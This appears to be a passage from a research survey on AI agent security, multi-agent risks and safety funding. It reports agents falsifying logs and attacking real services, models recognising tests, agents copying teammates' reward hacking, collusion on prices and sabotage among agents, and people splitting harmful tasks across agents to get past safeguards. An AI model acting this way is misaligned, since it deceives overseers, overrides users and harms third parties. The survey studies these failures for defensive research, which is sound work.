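The agent's output then becomes part of the input for its next step, so labels build up and never disappear. The office assistant might go through these steps in one morning:

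| What the assistant reads | Labels on everything it writes from then on |
|---|---|
| The manager's request | Manager |
| A supplier's email asking for a meeting | Manager, outsider |
| The October payment list | Manager, outsider, confidential |
| The manager's calendar | Manager, outsider, confidential, calendar |

The assistant now drafts a reply telling the supplier that "Tuesday at ten is fine." The reply contains no payment information, but it carries the confidential label, so a rule that keeps confidential data inside the firm would block it. Security researchers call this buildup of labels "label explosion." Once everything carries every label, the labels no longer separate confidential messages from harmless ones, and the deployer must either block nearly all outgoing messages or stop enforcing the rule.

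*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research:

- **Graded labels:** each output would carry an estimate of how much information it contains about each input. A small amount can still matter, however, since the answer to "is the firm about to close?" is a single yes or no.
- **Interventions:** researchers would remove or alter one input and see whether the agent's actions change. This requires running the model many times, and it can miss an influence when two inputs would each have been enough to cause the action.
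- **Interpretability:** researchers would trace influence through the model's internal workings, which would work only if their account of those workings were faithful to what the model really does.

A successful method would drop the labels that don't matter and keep the ones that do, even when an attacker wrote some of the inputs. Researchers also have to choose how much text each label covers. Labeling whole messages is practical, and a browser agent could label text by the website it came from. A digital signature can help a system decide when to make an exception for an outside document, but it proves only who wrote the document, which may still be unsafe.

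Nichols and colleagues examine the same difficulty in assistants shared by people who have access to different files. A system can restrict an agent's searches to files the person asking is allowed to open. But if the model itself has access to everyone's files, the researchers know of no method that reliably keeps each person's information confidential and is practical in most settings.

### Agent identity and reliable records

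When an agent places an order, the seller may want to know which agent it is and who authorised it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that common login standards assume predictable software with a single person or machine behind each login. An agent is less predictable and acts on someone else's authority.

It is also hard to say when two agents are the same. Owners of ordinary software can check its version number to see whether a newly discovered flaw affects their copy. An agent combines a model, prompts, tools and memory, each with its own versions, and a small change to the model's weights can alter the agent's behaviour considerably. Nichols and colleagues call for version labels for whole agents and a standard list of each agent's components, so that people who find a flaw in one agent can identify others that share it. They class both as engineering, along with a common way to verify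 an agent's identity.

Casper and Mindermann see more agreement on credentials for agents than on other agent infrastructure. But some popular agents ignore even the long-established files that specify what automated visitors may access on a website. Better credentials won't help much unless both agent developers and the services that agents deal with adopt them, so the problem is largely one of coordination.

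Activity records are a harder research problem because, as Nichols and colleagues explain, it is easy to make a record either reliable or readable but difficult to make it both. The software around the model can log every action and sign the log with a key that the agent can't reach. After a busy week, that log may be far too long for the office manager to read. A language model can summarise it, but the summary may omit or invent something. Nichols and colleagues hope that making these summaries accurate is easier than making models accurate in general, because the log contains everything the summary needs. A demanding test would be to hide a single objectionable action in a long log and measure how often the summary reports it.

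Preventing an agent from rewriting its own log is simpler. According to Nichols and colleagues, it requires only known techniques, such as storing the log outside the agent's environment, where entries can be added but not changed. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify their records. The Frontier Model Forum also raises privacy concerns. A complete record of an office assistant's work would include much of the staff's correspondence, and nobody has settled how to monitor agents closely without exposing that correspondence.

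### Recovery after a compromise

A technician can often remove a virus from an office computer by erasing the machine and restoring a clean copy. Nichols and colleagues describe a longer recovery process for an agent, which involves detecting the problem, isolating the agent, finding the cause, repairing the damage and verifying that the agent is trustworthy again. Verification is the least understood step. Nobody can prove that a newly released model works as intended, so proving that a compromised agent works as intended again is even harder. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting deliberately corrupted models, spent millions over six years and had some success, but its methods require some prior knowledge of the examples involved. As of June 2025, researchers had not extended these methods to the most advanced models.

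An attacker may be able to misdirect an agent by planting a false note in its memory, without corrupting the model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on false information long after the original source is gone. If somebody planted a note about a supplier's new bank account in March and the firm noticed in June, restoring the agent's memory from a May backup would bring the note back.

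Nichols and colleagues class several partial remedies as engineering. An agent could move to a safe state when something goes wrong, as a self-driving taxi slows down and stops. Its designers would have to decide what triggers this and whether the agent should first finish its current task. They would also want it to keep recording security logs, so that investigators have evidence, but stop writing to its memory, so that the attacker can't plant anything more there. Another option is a disposable agent, which the deployer copies from a checked template for one task and then discards. This avoids much of the cleanup, but the agent can't carry over what it learns, so an office assistant would forget which suppliers bill late.

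Neither remedy recovers an email or a payment that has already gone out. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus therefore lists the ability to reverse consequential actions alongside the ability to stop an agent. Researchers could measure progress by deliberately compromising test agents, repairing them, and checking whether a proposed test can tell the repaired agents from those still compromised.

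### Benchmarks and shared test environments

Researchers need good tests to tell whether they are solving these problems, and Xiang and colleagues argue that the existing ones create "a false sense of utility and security". Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which they call the most popular benchmark for prompt injection, require an agent to revise its plan or permissions along the way. A defence that fixed the plan at the start could therefore complete up to 91 tasks, or 94%, yet be useless for tracking down a software fault. Typical benchmark tasks take three or four steps, and the services involved rarely return an unexpected error.

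The simulated attacks are also too easy to recognise. They usually try to trigger one fixed action that has little to do with the user's task, such as posting misinformation when the user wanted a summary. If the user requested a $100 payment, a real attacker might instead change the amount to $1,000. Almost all benchmarks also use fixed attack messages, so they don't test defences against attackers who learn from failure.

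Progent checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues report that it reduced attack success from 41.2% to 2.2% in benchmark tests. Xiang and colleagues object that when Progent updates a policy automatically, it gives a model unfiltered text from outside, which an attacker could tailor to mislead that model. The benchmark doesn't test for this, because its attacks don't adapt to the defence. Later experiments by Kurakin and colleagues with adaptive attackers support the general point that success against fixed attacks doesn't show that a defence will stop adaptive ones.

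Casper and Mindermann describe difficulties that go beyond prompt injection. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers observe. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Casper and Mindermann also want evaluators to publish the system version, environment, task and success criteria, because results can depend heavily on the setup, as they did in OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident.

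Participants in the workshop behind the June 2025 agenda repeatedly asked for a shared test environment. Nichols and colleagues envision a realistic, configurable simulation that any developer could use or easily reproduce, covering settings such as company networks, phones and power grids. Good models of some of these settings, including power grid control systems, are hard to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum also wants standard tests with and without simulated attackers, since an agent may be unreliable on sensitive tasks even when nobody interferes.

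Casper and Mindermann ask for a different kind of infrastructure, which would let outside evaluators test a model without access to its weights and without telling the developer exactly which tests they ran. They believe suitable methods exist, and the remaining work is to build efficient systems and decide how much access each kind of evaluation requires.

A public environment makes results comparable, but developers can train their models on it. Keeping the tests secret prevents this, but it also prevents other researchers from reproducing the results. A public environment with a changing set of private tasks might be a reasonable compromise.

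Nichols and colleagues want simulations that an agent can't distinguish from the real world, because an agent that notices the difference may behave better than usual. But the more realistic a shared simulation becomes, the less its operators can rely on an agent to notice when its actions reach real systems. In Anthropic's tests, Claude attacked real companies after being told in its prompt that it was in a simulation.

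### Where the agendas agree and differ

All four agendas call for permissions that follow the task, and all treat prompt injection as unsolved. Three also call for better tests. The fourth, by Christodorescu and colleagues, doesn't, and its six problems also leave out identity, activity records and recovery, but it describes most precisely what goes wrong when security depends on a model. Nichols and colleagues cover more of an agent's lifecycle, but they don't include tracking labels through a model, and their workshop didn't rank its proposals.

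The Frontier Model Forum's open questions don't include label tracking or recovery, although its brief discusses poisoned memory elsewhere. The brief focuses more on users, including the questions of how tired they get of approval requests and how much privacy they lose to monitoring. The Singapore Consensus has the widest scope, but its main report has the least detail on agents. Its short section on building safer agents recommends isolation, identity systems, agent evaluations and attention to the organisation around the agent, but doesn't discuss label tracking or policy translation. The organisation belongs on that list because OpenAI had warnings before the breach of Hugging Face and didn't act on them effectively.

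Nichols and colleagues label each of their proposals as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need, and describe the labels as approximate. Most of the problems in this section turn out to have a scientific part and a practical part:

| Problem | Open science | Engineering or coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data | A precise definition, and a capable model that provably satisfies it | Recording which channel each piece of text came through |
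| Checkable policies | Translation from ordinary language with a known limit on errors | Enforcing a policy once somebody has written it |
| Open-ended authority | Telling a legitimate change of permissions from a manipulated one | Expiry dates, payment caps and limits on the number of uses |
| Information flow | Working out which inputs influenced an output | Labelling messages, files and web pages by source |
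| Identity and records | Short summaries that reliably report what matters | Credentials, version labels and logs that the agent can't alter |
| Recovery | Showing that a repaired agent is trustworthy | Safe stopping, withdrawn credentials and disposable copies |
| Evaluation | Estimating worst-case behaviour, and tests that a model can't recognise | A shared environment and common reporting rules |

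Practical work could start now and would prevent some harm before the open scientific problems are solved. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. But practical measures work best for limits that someone can state in advance, and the open problems mostly concern cases where that isn't possible.

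### Teaching agents to stop or ask

Some of those cases call for work on the model itself. Xiang and colleagues point out that when a user asks an agent to summarise all urgent emails, "urgent" could mean a deadline within 24 hours or a label that the user applies, and even a perfect model couldn't tell which without asking. They consider ambiguity a more basic reason to involve people than high stakes, because better models may eventually handle risky steps safely but can't determine a preference that the user never expressed.

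Software usually asks for permission through a prepared screen, like the one a phone shows before an app uses the camera. This works because the phone's makers know every permission in advance. Developers can't prepare a screen for every word a user might leave unclear, so something has to notice the ambiguity when it arises. In an agent, that is most likely the model, so training models to stop or ask is a research problem alongside policies and labels.

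The agendas cover parts of this work. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest using a model to ask users about gaps in their requests and decide when to show a permission screen. Xiang and colleagues propose that an agent ask most of its questions at the start of a task and learn the user's preferences over time, as a new human assistant does. The Frontier Model Forum expects people to review only steps that are consequential, sensitive, or ones the agent has low confidence in, which requires an agent that can tell when it is unsure.

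System-level defenses could make the model itself easier to secure. Xiang and colleagues argue that if the surrounding software limits a model to narrow questions about structured inputs, researchers can train it to answer those questions well rather than to resist every possible text. Good training also helps the software, because agents prone to reward hacking may try to evade the security policy themselves, as Christodorescu and colleagues warn.

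A benchmark that tests when an assistant asks for clarification would need to mix clear requests with ambiguous ones and count both missing and needless questions. If it counted only missing questions, an assistant that asked about every request would get a perfect score without saving its user any time. The benchmark would also need a simulated user who answers, which the experiments on excess authority lacked. Some scenarios should include an attacker, because a planted email could deceive the assistant into asking the manager whether to send the payment list to "the accountant's new address".

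## Risks that arise among many agents

The firm might add a second agent to pay bills alongside its office assistant, and the heating engineer might get one to send invoices and reminders. Both of the firm's agents could then respond to the same reminder by paying the invoice, so the firm would pay twice even though each agent had done its own job correctly. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem.

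### One principal or several

Some groups of agents have a single principal. The firm runs both the assistant and the payment agent, so it can divide the work between them, put one in charge of the other or switch both off. Other groups have several principals, whose agents meet on a shared system such as a calendar, a market or a code repository. The engineer's agent works for the engineer, so the firm can't give it orders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, covers agents that work across organisational boundaries in this way.

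*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) names three main ways a group of agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It sorts these by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a model on US driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Both rules are sound, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

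Agents can also interfere with each other because they are too similar. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that shared a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Even a small difference between agents may help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. When each agent's prompt contained a different number, the average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs with one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine agents the same number did not have this effect, and a third model made the same choice whatever its prompt contained.

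Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean that agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the rest. Suppose ten offices each need a visit from a heating engineer who has ten free slots. Every office's assistant tries to reserve three so that its manager can choose later. The first three assistants take nine slots, the fourth takes the last one, and six offices get nothing until somebody cancels, even though every assistant was trying to help its manager. The engineer could prevent this by limiting each office to one reservation, but no office could prevent it alone.

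Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. Petrol stations in Germany began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Research summarised by Hammond and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high. That software was much simpler than a language model. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without any channel still matched one another's public prices to the penny. This served the agents' principals well but would have meant higher prices for customers.

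### Capabilities spread over a network

Groups of agents might also do things that none of their members can do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. They think AGI could emerge from a network of specialised agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one model, which its developer can test before release.

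Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives a request for a financial analysis. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run calculations, then combines the results. Businesses have a reason to use such arrangements, because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks and they will buy cheaper specialists where they can. Common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. A network could therefore become generally capable without anyone having planned it, and there might be no clear moment when this happens. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks their members can't solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

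One proposal's main safeguard is a controlled market where agents deal with each other, kept apart from the open internet and real financial systems. People would check the agents' outputs before they affected anything outside the market. The proposal also includes monitoring, regulation and safety measures for each agent. The separation would make agents less useful, since an office assistant can't do much without real mail and suppliers.

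The hypothesis is about future networks, and the evidence from present ones is mixed. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for software flaws. They found 266 using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's flaws were in code that the independent agents were not told to search. In the code that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group gained mainly by choosing where to look, which falls well short of a new ability.

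There is stronger evidence that people can combine agents to get around safeguards. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded at a harmful task less than 3% of the time, but together succeeded 43% of the time. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a real case from 2025 in which hackers divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and had separate Claude agents carry them out. Both cases show that testing the safety of each component can miss what the combined system can do. Neither shows a capability emerging by itself, because a person designed the combination each time.

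### How cheating spreads

Three studies from autumn 2026 compare agents in groups with agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid preregistered the 17 experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but about 16,000 of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

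Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

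Neither comparison isolates the influence of the teammate. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents working by themselves to cheat. Nor did Vaid assign which agents in these live teams saw a cheat, so some of the gap may come from problems that were easier to cheat on. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats on display:

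| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One accepted cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% cheated |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still large. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six commercial models. In a separate experiment, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid suggests that agents who see an accepted cheat may copy it because they take the acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Both probably play a part. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code also cheated. If a team catches a cheat but leaves it in the shared record,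 other agents can still learn the method. Vaid proposes testing whether removing it would reduce cheating.

Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the visible cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

The spread also had limits. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), but the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. On one problem, in networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, although Vaid had planted a cheater in every network. Vaid also planted the first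 cheat in most of the other experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often this kind of cheating would start in ordinary work.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but followed ethical specifications less closely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason and for remedies. The problems they found came mostly from agents that kept to their assigned work, whereas agents in Vaid's teams broke an explicit rule.

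In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

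(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to give up. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the program among eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two least capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a better team, or that a team that is safe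 on one task will be safe on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a social psychology term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Single agents had a 24-point advantage averaged over the five models, which fell to 4 points after statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

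This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers observed those behaviours rather than assigning them, and the language model that classified them knew each run's outcome. On the recommender task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be chance.

The remedies also worked unevenly. The table gives the average improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

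| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who was a coder with authority to change any file, and a document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

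A higher score in the sepsis task isn't always better, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case. The gap shows that teams chose a different compromise from single agents, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the aligned one. They also tested only Claude models. The remedy creates a conflict for security engineers, because least privilege would keep each coder to its own files, as these coders mostly did, but somebody still needs enough access to repair the whole program.

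### One agent each, or one for everyone

A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but agents with different principals have no common employer to appoint one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each serve one user against a single coordinator that serves all the users. The 77 scenarios covered researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers merging code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a joint order or booking. The study tested up to five models and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

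| Results for Claude Opus 5 | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with patients' details spread over several calls: successful bookings | 85% | 70% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did, though the agents in these teams could message one another. Teams did far worse on the computing budget without messages. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without them, apparently because shared patient notes already contained the information they needed.

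Large teams of agents sharing a computing budget stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four took some action, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In another setting, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent, but Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide bad treatment of one user.

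Some of the gap also comes from the design of the experiments. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had received it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs, because the software let it order while messages were waiting. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 45% when rerun without the check. In the clinic, new instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The most important instruction was not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit. Only the teams received this instruction, so part of the original gap may have reflected poor priorities, which a coordinator can have too.

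The coordinator is a useful measure of what the group could have achieved, but real users often couldn't choose one. It would see all their requests, and ten offices competing for one engineer may not want to share their calendars. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, also point out that most systems are built around the instructions of one dominant user.

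### From simulations to deployed systems

All three studies made the task difficult by design. Vaid's agents couldn't pass every test honestly, the sepsis program couldn't meet both goals, and the shared resources couldn't satisfy every user. The experiments therefore estimate how often agents behave badly in such situations, but provide little evidence of how often those situations occur.

Suppose a firm gives its agents 1,000 programming tasks, ten of which have a faulty test (an invented figure). At the 7% rate for agents working alone, the agents would probably cheat on fewer than one of the ten. At the 94% rate, they would cheat on about nine. But if the agents already know that the system accepts whatever passes, the number rises only from about four to about ten. The firm's risk depends on the share of its tests that are faulty and the instructions it gives its agents, and an experiment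 can't supply either.

The problem could be smaller or larger outside the laboratory. Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models. Anderson is more concerned that if thousands of agents read the same code repository or popular website, one misleading page could affect all of them at once.

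The Hugging Face incident suggests that the laboratory findings are relevant. Anderson notes that one of OpenAI's agents justified continuing the attack on the grounds that its peers were doing it, which is close to what Vaid observed. But the agents probably found the shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour but not started it. The incident also happened in a test without the usual safeguards. The best evidence here from ordinary commercial use is the German petrol prices, which concern collusion between much simpler programs.

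### Would aligned agents and ordinary rules be enough?

A sceptic could accept these results and still doubt that groups of agents need much separate research. On this view, developers should make each agent follow its principal's wishes and obey rules. Managers, audits, booking limits, competition law and other institutions that already coordinate people would then handle most of the remaining risks.

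The experiments give this view considerable support. Claude Opus 5.5 ignored its cheating teammates. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents were each told to convert the same software into a different programming language. Older models sabotaged one another and often never reached a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Many of the successful remedies are also ordinary management practices, such as putting someone in charge of safety, telling everyone the priorities, and reading messages before placing an order. Hammond and colleagues themselves expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating.

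But developers would need to change how they check that an agent is aligned, because GPT-5.6 Luna looked fairly honest alone but cheated almost every time when it worked with other agents. A model that resists its teammates' influence in one study may also not resist it in another, since Vaid cites research in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A sceptic could reply that an agent that cheats because a teammate did was never well aligned. That seems right for Vaid's agents, which all had the rule in their instructions. It is less convincing for the coders in the sepsis task, because developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned task.

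Ordinary rules have a mixed record too. Peer review didn't reliably help the sepsis teams, and rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from cheating. Putting one agent in charge improved the use of the computing budget, but in the group orders, letting only a lead complete the purchase worked no better than rerunning the scenario. Human institutions are a good source of ideas, but researchers have to test each idea with agents before anyone relies on it.

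The sceptic's case is weakest where the agents have different principals. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent can be fully aligned with its principal and still come into conflict with other agents, because their principals want different things. Somebody with authority over the shared system then has to set the rules, as the heating engineer could by limiting reservations. The law usually sets the rules on collusion, but Hammond and colleagues warn that existing law may not cover agents that learn to keep prices high. Proving that such agents intended to collude may be impossible, and if they only watched one another's public prices, investigators would find no messages between them.

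## Who funds this research, and what the money covers

The heating engineer could limit each office to one reservation at almost no cost. Finding out which rules work when many firms' agents share a booking system costs more, because it takes researchers, computing time and a realistic place to run tests, and none of the ten offices has much reason to pay for these. Governments, charities and AI companies fund some of the work, and their grant programmes mostly support research on the model or on interactions among agents. Standards and commercial products exist for the system around a single agent, but little grant money goes specifically to it.

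Adding up the programmes' funding could count some money twice, because the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) each support several of them. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the US defence research agency DARPA also fund AI safety or security research, so a topic that the programmes described here leave out may have a funder elsewhere.

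### Grants for research on the model

The Alignment Project, led by AISI, funds research on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total later rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA.

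AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of £450,000 each.

AISI describes three of the projects in detail, and two are about the model itself. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. That might help an office assistant determine whether a web page is accurate, but the assistant must separately determine whether to follow instructions in an email. The third comes closer to the system around the model. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying the institutions and "rules of the game" that could govern AI systems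 after deployment.

When AISI announced the awards, it promised that applications for another round would open in the summer. It has since closed the programme to applications. AISI writes in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted teams that did not receive awards therefore have no second round to enter.

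Four AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences, support the AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023 and has over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the fund's aims as responsible development of the most advanced models, lower risks from them, and independent, standardised evaluations of their capabilities and safety. These aims centre on models, but evaluating a model could include testing how it uses tools.

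Schmidt Sciences also has a Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes this programme and Schmidt Sciences' AI Agents programme together as supporting foundational work on risks from advanced AI systems. That description could cover research on permissions or information flow, but it doesn't mention either specifically.

Company grants can be much smaller. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, which develops the Inkling models, offered up to $50,000 per grant in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the lab invites work on open-weight models, including safeguards that survive further training, early signs of reward hacking, and the worst harm a model could do after release. One suggested question is whether a model that learns planning and tool use separately could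 combine them into dangerous behaviour it was never shown. Credits would suit a study like that of Yang and colleagues, who trained small models to choose less powerful tools. Because credits don't pay salaries, they mostly help researchers who already have one.

### Standards for the system around one agent

The clearest public effort on the software that surrounds a single agent is in standards. On 17 February 2026, CAISI, part of NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open-source protocols (shared rules for how agents communicate), and researching agent security and identity. NIST announced no budget for the initiative.

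According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative includes some funding from the National Science Foundation, whose Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems programme supports the development and security of open-source software, including agent protocols. NIST itself researches how agents prove who they are and develops security evaluations that customers could use to compare products.

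Much of the early output was consultation. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts over 80 substantive replies to NIST's request for comments on agent security. NIST published its own analysis in May. That analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, promote standards and make it easier to share information.

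Work on identity has moved slowly. Twelve days before the launch, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses. NIST staff published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October. The demonstration was still only planned in November, according to the notice for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

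Guidance on incidents came faster. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test very capable agents. (NSA is the US signals intelligence agency and CISA the civilian cybersecurity agency. The document calls advanced AI "super intelligence", and CAISI has a new name to match, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

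The practices cover a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. A prompt injection attack doesn't count by itself, because an attacker gave the instruction. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would qualify, but an office assistant forwarding a file because of a planted email would not. Near misses count separately, which matters because OpenAI's early warnings were roughly near misses.

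Several of the practices address what went wrong in that incident. Operators should restrict communication among agents to intended channels, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and assume that agents will often find and exploit faulty settings. After an incident, they should verify and strengthen containment before restarting, then inform affected parties, the government and the public. The advice is sensible and most of it relies on known engineering, but the document sets no penalty for operators that ignore it.

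On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on agent systems and the defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The draft comes from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme, and three agencies wrote the incident practices, so crediting the initiative with everything published since February would overstate its role. The output so far consists of guidance, drafts and summaries of comments. These can spread good practice and give researchers a common vocabulary, but they provide no money for research into how to track confidential information through a model.

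### Grants for interactions among agents

Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, announced a joint funding call worth up to $10 million on 11 June 2026, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The call covers the risks from large groups of interacting agents deployed by different parties, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Projects last one to two years, with smaller awards of up to $300,000 and larger ones of up to $1 million.

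Applications closed in early August. The funders planned to name the recipients in autumn 2026, but they don't appear to have done so by early December.

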